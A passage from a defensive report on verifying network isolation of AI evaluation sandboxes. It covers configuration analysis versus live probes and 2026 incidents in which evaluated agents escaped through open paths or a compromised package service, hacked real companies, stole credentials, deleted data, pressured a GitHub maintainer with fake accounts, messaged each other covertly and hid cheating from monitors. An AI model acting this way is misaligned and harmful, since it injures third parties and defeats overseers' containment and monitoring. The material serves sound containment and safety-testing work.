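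Course material from the University of Washington calls Dijkstra's remark accurate "but largely immaterial", since the purpose of testing is to build confidence, even in safety-critical work. The calculation above supports this. Before the test, the odds of an open path were 1 to 19. A pass on the 90% test cuts them to about 1 to 186, which is far from proof but a large reduction for a few minutes' work.

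Dijkstra's point still holds for faults that the test doesn't cover. Suppose the 5% prior consists of 4% for the kinds of fault that the tester seeded in the copy and 1% for kinds that nobody thought of. If the test catches 90% of the first group and none of the second, the chance of an open path after a pass is about 1.5%. Perfecting the test for the first group would only lower that to 1.1%, because more probes of the same kind won't find faults in the second. Dijkstra's answer for the multiplier was to stop treating it as a black box and use its internal structure to show that it was correct. An evaluator can also examine a sandbox's structure by reading its policies, routes and container settings.

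## Can checking the configuration replace live probes?

An evaluator who can read a sandbox's policies, routes and firewall rules can work out, without sending a packet, what the sandbox should be able to reach. The quick way is to read one setting, such as whether internet access is on. Reachability analysis is more thorough. It uses all the rules together to calculate which packets could get from the sandbox to the database.

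| Method | Covers | Assumes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a setting | Whatever that setting controls | The platform applies the setting and nothing overrides it | Other rules; failures of enforcement |
| Reachability analysis | Every address and port in the model | The model contains every relevant rule and treats it as the real equipment does | Anything outside the model; failures of enforcement |
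| Live probe | One path at one moment, including enforcement | The probe works and the tester reads the outcome correctly | Every path and moment the tester didn't try |

### Reading a setting

LatticeFlow AI, which has a platform for evaluating AI systems, offers a configuration check for Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service that runs agents in cloud containers. According to the company's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)*, the check fetches the environment's network configuration and returns 1 if an allowlist limits outgoing traffic, or 0 if the network is unrestricted. The company says the check does not verify that the allowlist is enforced.

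A 0 is a good reason to stop before running any probes. A 1 is harder to interpret, because very different sandboxes get the same score. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* says that an environment with "limited" networking and no other network settings can't contact any hosts. Switching on access for package managers opens 36 hosts, including GitHub and several container registries, and Anthropic can change that list. Both environments score 1, and so would one whose allowlist included the public hostname of a customer database.

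The allowlist may also be incomplete. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* points out that the container can also contact some of Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't keep versions of these environments, so an evaluator who records only the score can't later show which settings a session used.

Checking the configuration sometimes covers routes that a probe can't. Under limited networking, the list of allowed hosts also governs Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools, but under unrestricted networking it doesn't. These tools run on Anthropic's servers, so probes sent from the container wouldn't show whether the list applies to them.

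A related check, LatticeFlow AI's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)*, covers whether an agent with administrator privileges can get out of its container. It returns 1 for every cloud environment because Anthropic guarantees the isolation. Since the check can't return 0 for these environments, its result shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely an escape is, and a scorecard should list it as "argued". For environments that customers host themselves, the check raises an error, which is much better than passing them by default.

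Someone who reads only the settings file can also wrongly conclude that a network policy exists. Red Hat, which sells the Kubernetes platform OpenShift, warns that a deployment template can leave out a policy without reporting an error, even when the settings file has policies switched on. Reading the policies from the cluster itself avoids this mistake, though the cluster may still not enforce them.

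### Hawk's advice before a sensitive run

According to Hawk's documentation as of 2 December 2026, the platform still had no isolation probe of its own. METR instead tells users to read settings that include the lists of permitted domains, address ranges and broader network groups. An asterisk or the word "world" in these lists opens access to the internet, so either should appear only where users intend to allow it.

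However, METR points out that when Hawk's own proxy carries the sandbox's traffic, the list of domains is empty even if the agent can reach several named hosts. Those hosts are in the proxy's network policy instead. An evaluator who didn't know this could conclude from the empty list that the sandbox was offline.

METR also recommends launching one small run first. At the strict isolation level, Hawk won't start a run if it can't apply one of its controls, so a successful start is some evidence that they are in place. The cluster also checks each pod's final specification after other software may have modified it, which is more reliable than reading the original file. But that check doesn't cover the pod's network policies, and neither step attempts a forbidden connection. Adding a few probes to the small run would cover much of what these checks miss.

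### Following every packet at once

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) introduced a general way to calculate reachability. It treats a packet's header, which holds its addresses and ports, as a string of bits. A pattern of 0s, 1s and x's, where x can be either, describes a set of packets. The method models each router or firewall as a function that takes the set of packets going in and returns the set coming out.

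To find out whether one machine can reach another, the analysis starts with the set of all packets the first machine could send and applies the functions along each path to the second, in order. If the set is empty at the end of every path, no packet can arrive.

In the fictional deployment, suppose that a firewall in front of the results database accepts connections on TCP 5432 from any machine in the cluster, because the runner is there. With only the original policy in force, the calculation for the agent container is short:

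```
leaving the agent container:   every address, every port
after the network policy:      task container, TCP 80
                               10.20.6.8, TCP 443
after routing to 10.20.4.15:   nothing
```

With the colleague's over-broad policy added, it ends differently:

```
leaving the agent container:   every address, every port
after both network policies:   task container, TCP 80
                               10.20.6.8, TCP 443
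                               10.20.0.0/16, every port
after routing to 10.20.4.15:   10.20.4.15, every port
after the database's firewall: 10.20.4.15, TCP 5432
```

The final set isn't empty, so packets from the agent container can arrive at the database. A TCP connection also needs replies to get back, so the tester repeats the calculation in the other direction.

At the routing step, the analysis compares the patterns bit by bit. An x matches either 0 or 1, but if one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1, no packet matches both patterns.

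```
database    10.20.4.15     00001010 00010100 00000100 00001111
mirror      10.20.6.8      00001010 00010100 00000110 00001000
new range   10.20.0.0/16   00001010 00010100 xxxxxxxx xxxxxxxx
```

The mirror's address differs from the database's in the third group, so permission to contact the mirror doesn't allow traffic to the database. The new range covers every address that starts with the same two groups as the database's, so it includes the database.

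That single pattern covers 65,536 addresses. Probing every TCP port on all of them at a thousand probes a second would take about 50 days. The tester can also ask for everything the sandbox can reach. The answer would include any reachable copy of the database in that range, even one missing from the list of closed destinations.

Some devices rewrite packet addresses. If the database has a second address through a Kubernetes Service, a packet the agent sends to that address arrives at 10.20.4.15 with its destination address changed. Kazemian and colleagues run the functions backwards from the destination to recover the original packets, which would show the tester which Service address was open.

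The method is fast enough for real networks. The researchers tried it on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. Building the model took about two and a half minutes, and checking reachability between two parts of the network then took 13 seconds on average. The checks confirmed the security restrictions described in the administrator's comments in the configuration.

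### Only as good as the model

Header space analysis normally starts from the forwarding rules already installed in the network. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* points out that it can therefore find an error only after the network has produced it. Batfish, an open-source tool, instead reads the configuration files, simulates how the routers would respond to them, and checks the resulting forwarding rules. An evaluator can use it to examine a proposed routing or firewall change before anyone applies it.

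Batfish can also examine conditions that a probe would rarely encounter. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the paper that introduced it, gives the example of a misconfigured backup route, which causes trouble only after a failure. While the main route is working, a probe takes that route and can correctly report "blocked" even if the backup route is misconfigured.

A simulated router may behave differently from a real one. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes the Batfish team's ten years of dealing with this problem. Most of the errors came from behaviour that manufacturers hadn't documented, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to a filter that nobody has defined. The team rarely traced errors to differences between software versions, which people commonly blame. It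 now tests unusual configurations in an emulator, and says that this has greatly reduced the errors but can't guarantee that the models match reality.

Brown and colleagues also found that users struggled to state what they wanted to check. "Set A of hosts should reach set B" could mean that every host in A reaches every host in B, or that only some do. Isolation requires that no container in the sandbox can reach any forbidden destination. Network engineers are often uninterested in violations that involve forged source addresses, but an evaluator should look at them before dismissing them, because an agent with administrator privileges may be able to forge packets.

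Amazon offers a commercial version of this kind of analysis, VPC Reachability Analyzer, for networks in its cloud. The user chooses a source, a destination, a port and a protocol. According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the tool builds a model of the configuration and sends no packets. It lists each hop if a path exists, and otherwise identifies a component that blocks the path, such as a route table or a firewall rule.

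The tool has gaps that matter for a sandbox, though. It analyses only IPv4, so it can't help with half of the 96 checks in the fictional matrix. It doesn't support firewall rules based on domain names, and the components listed in AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* (2026) don't include Kubernetes network policies. If the fictional cluster ran on AWS, the tool could correctly report that the cluster's machines can reach the database, because the runner needs that access. But the report wouldn't show whether the agent container can reach it too.

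A related tool, Network Access Analyzer, searches for any path that matches a description. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) says that the tool doesn't report paths that leave through the internet and come back. If a sandbox had internet access and the database had a public address, the agent might be able to connect over a path the tool doesn't list.

Kubernetes platforms differ in ways that a general model may get wrong. Red Hat gives two examples from OpenShift. DNS there uses port 5353, so a policy that permits lookups on port 53 has no effect. Pods that share their host machine's network are exempt from network policies. The exemption is more dangerous for a tester, because an analysis that overlooked it would report that such a pod couldn't reach the database when no policy was restricting it.

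A model also goes out of date. Header space analysis works from snapshots, so it can miss a path that opens and closes between two of them. *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) adapts the method to check changes in real time.

### When the analysis and the probe disagree

A configuration check calculates reachability from a model of the network, so a missing probe program doesn't affect it, and errors in the model don't affect live probes. Using both methods is therefore much closer to running two independent tests than running the same probe twice is. If their results differ, the difference also helps locate the fault.

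Suppose the fictional cluster uses Cilium and somebody has removed the colleague's over-broad policy. One policy now selects the agent container, and it permits only the task container and the package mirror. According to the analysis, no packet can reach 10.20.4.15. The tester then probes the database, and the probe's random string appears in the database's log. The row fails despite the analysis, even though the policy looks correct.

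Cilium's flow log can help, because it records which part of the policy logic decided each connection. CNCF's *Safely managing Cilium network policies in Kubernetes* (2025), a tutorial from the foundation that hosts both projects, lists the codes. Three results would point to different faults:

| Code in the flow log | Meaning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | A rule permitted the connection | A rule that the analysis left out or misread |
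| 4 | Default denial is off | An option inside the policy |
| 6 | Cilium would have denied it, but was only auditing | A temporary setting on that pod |

In this case, the log shows code 4. A Cilium policy normally blocks any traffic it doesn't allow, but the policy format has an option that turns this blocking off. CNCF recommends the option for previewing a new policy, because administrators can see what the policy would block without breaking anything. Somebody turned blocking off for a preview and forgot to turn it back on. The analysis program was written for standard Kubernetes policies, which have no such option, so it treated blocking as on.

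The tester now has to fix both the option in the policy and the model that didn't account for it. The probe should then report "blocked", and the analysis should still find no path. The analysis alone would have passed the sandbox, and the probe alone would have shown the open path but not its cause.

If the log had shown code 6, the cause would have been audit mode, which an administrator sets on a running pod rather than in the policy files. That setting disappears when Cilium's agent on the machine restarts. Someone testing after a restart would find that both methods agree and would see no sign that earlier runs had been exposed.

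The probe and the analysis often disagree in the other direction too. Suppose the colleague's policy is back and the database is down for an upgrade. The probe times out, but the analysis finds a path on TCP 5432 and traces it to the second policy. The tester should fail the row and have the policy removed. According to an answer in the AWS forum thread *AWS Reachability Analyzer says this path works but in reality it fails*, the tool reports success if a path exists, even when no server is listening at the other end.

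Sometimes the analysis is wrong. In another thread, *Why ping works but Reachability Analyzer does not for strongSwan and VPN*, a live ping succeeded along a path that the tool couldn't confirm. The path depended on the settings of strongSwan, a program for private network connections, and Amazon's model doesn't include those settings.

A cautious rule is to treat a path as open if either method shows it as open, until somebody can explain why the two disagree. This will produce some false alarms, especially where the model can't interpret a firewall's rules. The evaluator can record the explanation in the scorecard.

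Running the analysis first makes sense because it puts no traffic on the production network and may find an open path within minutes. The tester can then probe every critical row and add probes where the model is weakest, such as for IPv6, Service addresses and pods that share the host's network.

### What neither method sees

Both methods will report that the agent container can contact the package mirror, as the evaluator intended. Header space analysis normally ignores a packet's contents because it assumes they don't affect how the network handles the packet. But the contents do affect what the mirror does after receiving the packet, so the analysis can't show whether a flaw in the mirror's software would open an indirect path to the database.

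Configuration analysis also misses stolen credentials, for a similar reason. If an agent finds an administrator's password for the mirror, it can log in over the same permitted connection that it uses to download packages. The addresses and ports are identical, so the analysis and a live probe both give the same results as they would without the stolen password.

Neither method accounts for unknown software vulnerabilities. A model is accurate only if every device follows its rules, and a probe tests only how the devices handle ordinary traffic. If an undiscovered kernel flaw let the agent take over the host machine, both results would be unreliable. A separate firewall in front of the database could still stop the agent, but only if it admits just the runner's machine and the sandbox runs on a different one. The firewall in the fictional deployment admits the whole cluster, so it would not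 stop the agent.

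## Would a network test have caught the 2026 incidents?

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI each disclosed that agents under evaluation had targeted real organisations over the internet. Anthropic believed its agents had no internet access, OpenAI's agents could contact only an internal package service, and UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. A network test of the sandboxes would have given a different result in each case.

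### The open path at Irregular

Irregular is a company that builds and runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations that Irregular had built. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither company knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents over seven runs:

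| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it couldn't abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
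| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's internet-facing application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |

The Opus 4.7 runs reached a production database with several hundred rows of data. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that it designed the exercise to test whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's production database. Its engineers chose a company name they thought was fictional, but the name matched a real domain. The instructions gave the model both the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

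Other developers' models did the same. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident in which an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for the site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) says Meta confirmed the misconfiguration and the intrusion but did not confirm a news report that the model had altered the company's internal environment. As of August, Meta had not released a full incident report.

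Irregular says the problem originated in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of the three incidents it first disclosed involved a different fictional scenario. If Anthropic is right, a tester would have had to probe several environments to find every open path.

### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing past transcripts, the records of what each agent did. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

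Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents for the first search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in it. That incident was from January 2026, three months before any of the others.

The mistake was apparently in choosing which runs to examine, so reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully wouldn't have helped. If someone had tested each environment for internet access beforehand and stored the result with its runs, Anthropic could have looked up which runs had access.

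Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, just under 2% of the total. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

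Checking that a scan finds the known incidents again is a useful positive control, but the sample is small. If the scan detects four incidents out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 100%. That interval also assumes the four are representative of any other incidents in the transcripts, and an incident that looked very different might be harder to find.

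Transcripts of cybersecurity exercises are also hard to search because they are full of attacks the agent was supposed to carry out. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's repeated descriptions of its surroundings as a simulation. A network log records connections to public addresses regardless of how the agent describes its surroundings.

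*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points out that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding what they have done, which has made incidents like these easier to notice. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December.

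### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. It had the same role as the package mirror in the fictional deployment.

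Agents had been getting online through this service for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails |
| 26 May | Agents succeed; around the same time, an internal team observes disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
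| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has administrator access to the package service and take it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online; three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 9 July | OpenAI's outbound controls refuse an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet; the agent gets out through the package service instead |
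| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own research infrastructure leads to an investigation |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI realized on 20 July, the day after the alert, that its own agents were responsible.

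The alert came from the agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The controls that eventually raised the alarm had therefore not detected the attack itself. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. By 27 June, responders had found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered, when they repaired the service in early July.

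Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

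The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI's account of the warnings in May is therefore unverified, although the company had little to gain from describing warnings it hadn't acted on.

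### Internet access by design at UK AISI

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents attacked simulated networks. UK AISI had enabled internet access so that the agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse.

The evaluation consisted of 122 runs by agents based on seven models. In 10 of these runs, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent events.

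The gravest of these actions targeted an open-source project on GitHub, where an agent proposed a change that contained malicious code. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox and that none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems.

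XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both later found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models detect that they are being evaluated.

### What a basic probe would have shown

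The probe results in this table are inferences from how the organisations describe their networks. The basic probe is a direct connection from the sandbox to a test server on the public internet.

| | Anthropic's models at Irregular | OpenAI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | Packages only, through an internal service | Open |
| How the agents got out | A path left open by mistake | A compromised package service | The permitted connection |
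| Direct probe of a public test server | Reached: fail | Blocked: pass | Reached: pass |
| Direct probe of the evaluator's own database | Probably blocked: pass | Probably blocked: pass | Probably blocked: pass |
| Check most likely to have revealed the problem | The same public probe, from every machine in the exercise | A public probe from the package service | A review of whether the agents needed open access |
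| What revealed it in practice | A search of old transcripts | An alert about activity on internal systems | An alert about outgoing traffic |

In all three incidents, if the evaluator had tested only whether its sandbox could reach its own production database, the sandbox would probably have passed, and that result would have been correct.

### A probe at Irregular

The inference that a network test would have caught the problem is strongest for Irregular, because the agents' own connections show that the path was open. A probe of a public test server should have returned a valid token, so the row should have failed. Anthropic's list of measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner includes careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations.

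The result could have depended on where the test was run, though. Anthropic says the container in the Opus 4.7 incident had direct internet access, but describes the misconfiguration more generally as affecting machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation. If the open path in some exercises began at a machine other than the agent's own container, a probe from that container could have reported "blocked". The equivalent mistake in the fictional deployment would be testing the agent container but not the task container.

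The tester would also have needed evidence from outside the sandbox. After a long investigation, Anthropic's internal research model wrongly concluded that the internet it could reach was a full replica. Mythos 5 didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections and took this as a sign of simulation. A tester who ran the same checks from inside could have made the same mistake, especially in an exercise built to look realistic. The log on the tester's own public server would have shown whether the sandbox could reach the real internet.

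A probe of Anthropic's internal databases would have missed the problem, because these evaluations ran on separate infrastructure. In the Opus 4.7 exercise, the agent was also supposed to reach a simulated production database, so a scorecard row reading only "cannot reach the production database" would have been ambiguous.

A test that reached the internet might still have counted as a pass if the tester had expected the path to be open. Anthropic attributes the problem partly to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, so the tester would have needed an expected result that both companies had agreed on. The tester could have taken one from the evaluation prompt, which stated that the agent had no internet access.

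A probe is also much better than waiting for an agent to misbehave, because it can find an open path before any agent uses it. In Anthropic's first review, six runs out of 141,006 led to an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a thousand independent runs have a 90% chance of passing without an incident. An evaluator might then trust a sandbox that had been online throughout, though a single working probe would have revealed the connection. If the same mistake caused the January incident and the later ones, a probe that detected it in January could have prevented all of them.

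### A probe at OpenAI

At OpenAI, an agent came close to running the direct probe itself on 9 July, when it tried to reach the internet directly and the outbound controls blocked it. The agent had already taken control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox, so a probe from that machine would probably have been blocked too. A tester would have correctly recorded a pass, even though the agent got online through the package service that same day.

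A direct probe doesn't detect routes through a permitted service, so for those routes it is the always-passing test in the earlier probability table. The prior should also have been much higher than 5% after 26 May, because by then somebody at OpenAI had seen agents with internet access they weren't supposed to have.

A probe sent from the package service would have been more informative. The agents used the service to reach outside sites unrelated to software packages, including a public bug tracker on 8 July, so the service must have been able to connect to them. A probe from the service would therefore probably have reached a public test server. The service needed some internet access to fetch packages, so whether that result counted as a failure would have depended on the written requirement. If the requirement had allowed only named package registries, the test would have failed, and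 OpenAI could have narrowed the service's access before anyone knew about the flaws in its software.

Retesting the known route after the repair would have been falsely reassuring. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through by exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw. A tester who repeated the old method on 6 July could have correctly recorded it as blocked while there was still another way out through the service.

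The checks that keep samples apart would have had a similar blind spot. A direct connection from one sandbox to another was probably impossible, but about 1,200 agents communicated through the service they shared. The random-marker check for shared storage would probably have revealed this in May or June, when the agents could leave messages using the ordinary credentials OpenAI had given them. After the rebuild they used a different method, which the same check might have missed.

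The tester also could not have known to list Hugging Face, which the agents chose because they thought it held information about their tasks. A public test server can stand in for any outside organisation in a test of general internet access, but it is a poor substitute when a proxy or package service allows some sites and blocks others.

### A probe at UK AISI

A connectivity test would probably have found nothing wrong at UK AISI. The scorecard would have listed the public internet as "open", so that row would have correctly passed when a probe reached it. The rows for the institute's own systems would probably have passed too, because UK AISI had used virtual machines to isolate the agents from the rest of its infrastructure.

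UK AISI wanted the agents to download tools, which doesn't obviously require access to every site on the internet. Under a narrower requirement, such as "may contact only the sites that host these tools", the same probe's connection to an unrelated test server would have counted as a failure. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and says it did not revisit its decision to allow open access here quickly enough as models became more capable.

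An allowlist would have helped only partly. It could have blocked Tor, which the agent used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and the file-transfer service through which it contacted people. But the evaluator might well have allowed GitHub, which hosts many security tools, and the agent's fake accounts and malicious code were there too. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. It is hard to write a network rule that lets an agent download tools from GitHub but stops it from putting pressure on a maintainer there.

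## What changes when the agent itself looks for a way out?

The fictional matrix runs the same 96 checks every time, and no check depends on the result of another. An agent looking for a way out uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. It keeps any access it gains, and it can attack the services it is allowed to contact. OpenAI's models did this in July. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that they used a package proxy to leave a sandbox that had no direct internet access.

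*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes similar persistence in UK AISI's OpenClaw experiment, in which an agent tried to learn about its surroundings. Researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found another way to recover the same information. When they added a proxy to hide the institute's internal addresses, the agent went around it and still identified the institute. A test that checked only for the leaks found in the first round could have passed while the agent was using a new one.

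### When every row passes and the agent still gets out

Suppose the fictional deployment's network policies are all correct, but the package mirror's software has a flaw that nobody knows about. An agent that wants to read the scores could get there in three steps:

| Step | Scorecard row |
|---|---|
| The agent container contacts the package mirror | Expected open, reached: pass |
| The agent takes control of the mirror | None |
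| The mirror contacts the results database | None, unless the tester also probed from the mirror |

The row for the direct path to 10.20.4.15 still correctly reads "blocked" while the agent is reading the database.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, draws a similar lesson from the OpenAI incident. Controls that each look acceptable on their own can together leave a path out. Raftari recommends that security reviews list an agent's tools and also test what it can reach by combining its tools and access.

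The scorecard's detection rate doesn't apply to this threat either. The tester estimated it by introducing mistakes that people make, such as too wide an address range. Such a mistake leaves a path open before the agent arrives, and one working probe can find it. A capable agent can also open a path that was closed during the test, and it has a strong incentive to try routes that the tester left out. A test might catch 90% of misconfigurations but almost none of the routes that such an agent would use, so using 90% in the earlier probability calculation would make the sandbox look safer than it is.

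*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests two tests that resemble the threat more closely. Evaluators could instruct capable models to try to escape from production sandboxes. They could also check whether an agent that has taken over a supporting service, such as a package proxy, could then reach the internet or other internal networks. The second test is a more adversarial version of probing from the package mirror.

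### Anthropic's pre-engagement procedure

In August 2026, Anthropic published a procedure for testing a sandbox with the model that will later run in it. Anthropic asks every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the procedure, and says it also does so internally. The model first reviews the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape while people supervise closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

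Anthropic gives reasons for only some of these conditions, but the others aren't hard to work out.

Having the model read the sandbox's configuration is safer than having it attack the sandbox, so it makes sense to do that first. The model might notice the colleague's over-broad network policy, for example, and the evaluator could remove it before the escape attempt. The review may also give the model ideas about where to look for a way out.

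**Human supervision.** A supervisor has to be able to end the attempt, and should watch the commands and network logs because the model's own account of what it did isn't enough. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models didn't reliably admit attempted cheating when asked about it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

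The test should run without internet access, so that a model that gets out of the sandbox can't reach someone else's systems. An instruction to stop is weak protection, because the model may follow it only after it has broken in. Raftari describes three cases from May 2026 in which Google's Gemini entered real organisations' systems during an evaluation by Irregular. Google said the model stopped each time, but by then it already had access.

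Without a second sandbox around the first, a successful escape puts the model on the evaluator's own machines. In the fictional deployment, the tester would build copies of both containers and the mirror, along with a dummy database, inside an isolated virtual machine. The copy can't be perfect, because a mirror with no internet access can't fetch packages from public registries. The tester would need to supply a stand-in registry, and might still miss a flaw that only the real one exposes.

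When the agent finds a way out, the test should stop and report the way out and its location to the evaluator. Letting the agent continue would show more about what it could do next, but it would also put the outer sandbox at risk.

Anthropic also says that partners should ideally test at length, because some evaluations involve hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out on each run. It would then have about a 1% chance of finding a way out during ten escape attempts, but a 63% chance during an evaluation with 1,000 runs. Ten failed attempts would be very weak evidence that the evaluation was safe to start.

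A separate step is to confirm that the tasks are solvable, since agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task. In a UK AISI cyber evaluation that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but UK AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

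The procedure protects only the sandboxes where evaluators use it. Anthropic had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since developing Claude Mythos Preview. The company acknowledges that its wider security work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, whose scenarios Edera used to test its product, measures how well models can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 public scenarios, each with a planted weakness of a known kind. Four scenarios concern the system that manages the containers, eight the software that runs them, and six the host's kernel.

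The agent works in a container inside a virtual machine. It succeeds if it retrieves a secret string from the virtual machine's file system, which it shouldn't be able to read from the container. The agent knows its goal is to escape, but normally isn't told what the weakness is. If it escapes the container, the virtual machine still separates it from the evaluator's computer. However, the agent has an internet connection, so this set-up is less strict than the one Anthropic recommends.

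In the original experiments, each model had five attempts at each scenario. The best models succeeded in about half of their attempts overall, but none solved a scenario at either of the two highest difficulty levels. The researchers then tested newer models and raised the budget per attempt from 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding.

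Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models in the first group, in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview less than five months later. Some of the improvement may come from the budget, which was 40 times larger.

The result is bad news about containers with known weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether a particular sandbox has any. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) separates the two questions. SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can exploit a vulnerability that exists, while properties of the sandbox affect how many vulnerabilities there are and how easily an agent can reach them. For a single weakness, the relationship is roughly:

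```
P(escape) = P(the sandbox has the weakness)
            × P(the model finds and uses it, if it is there)
```

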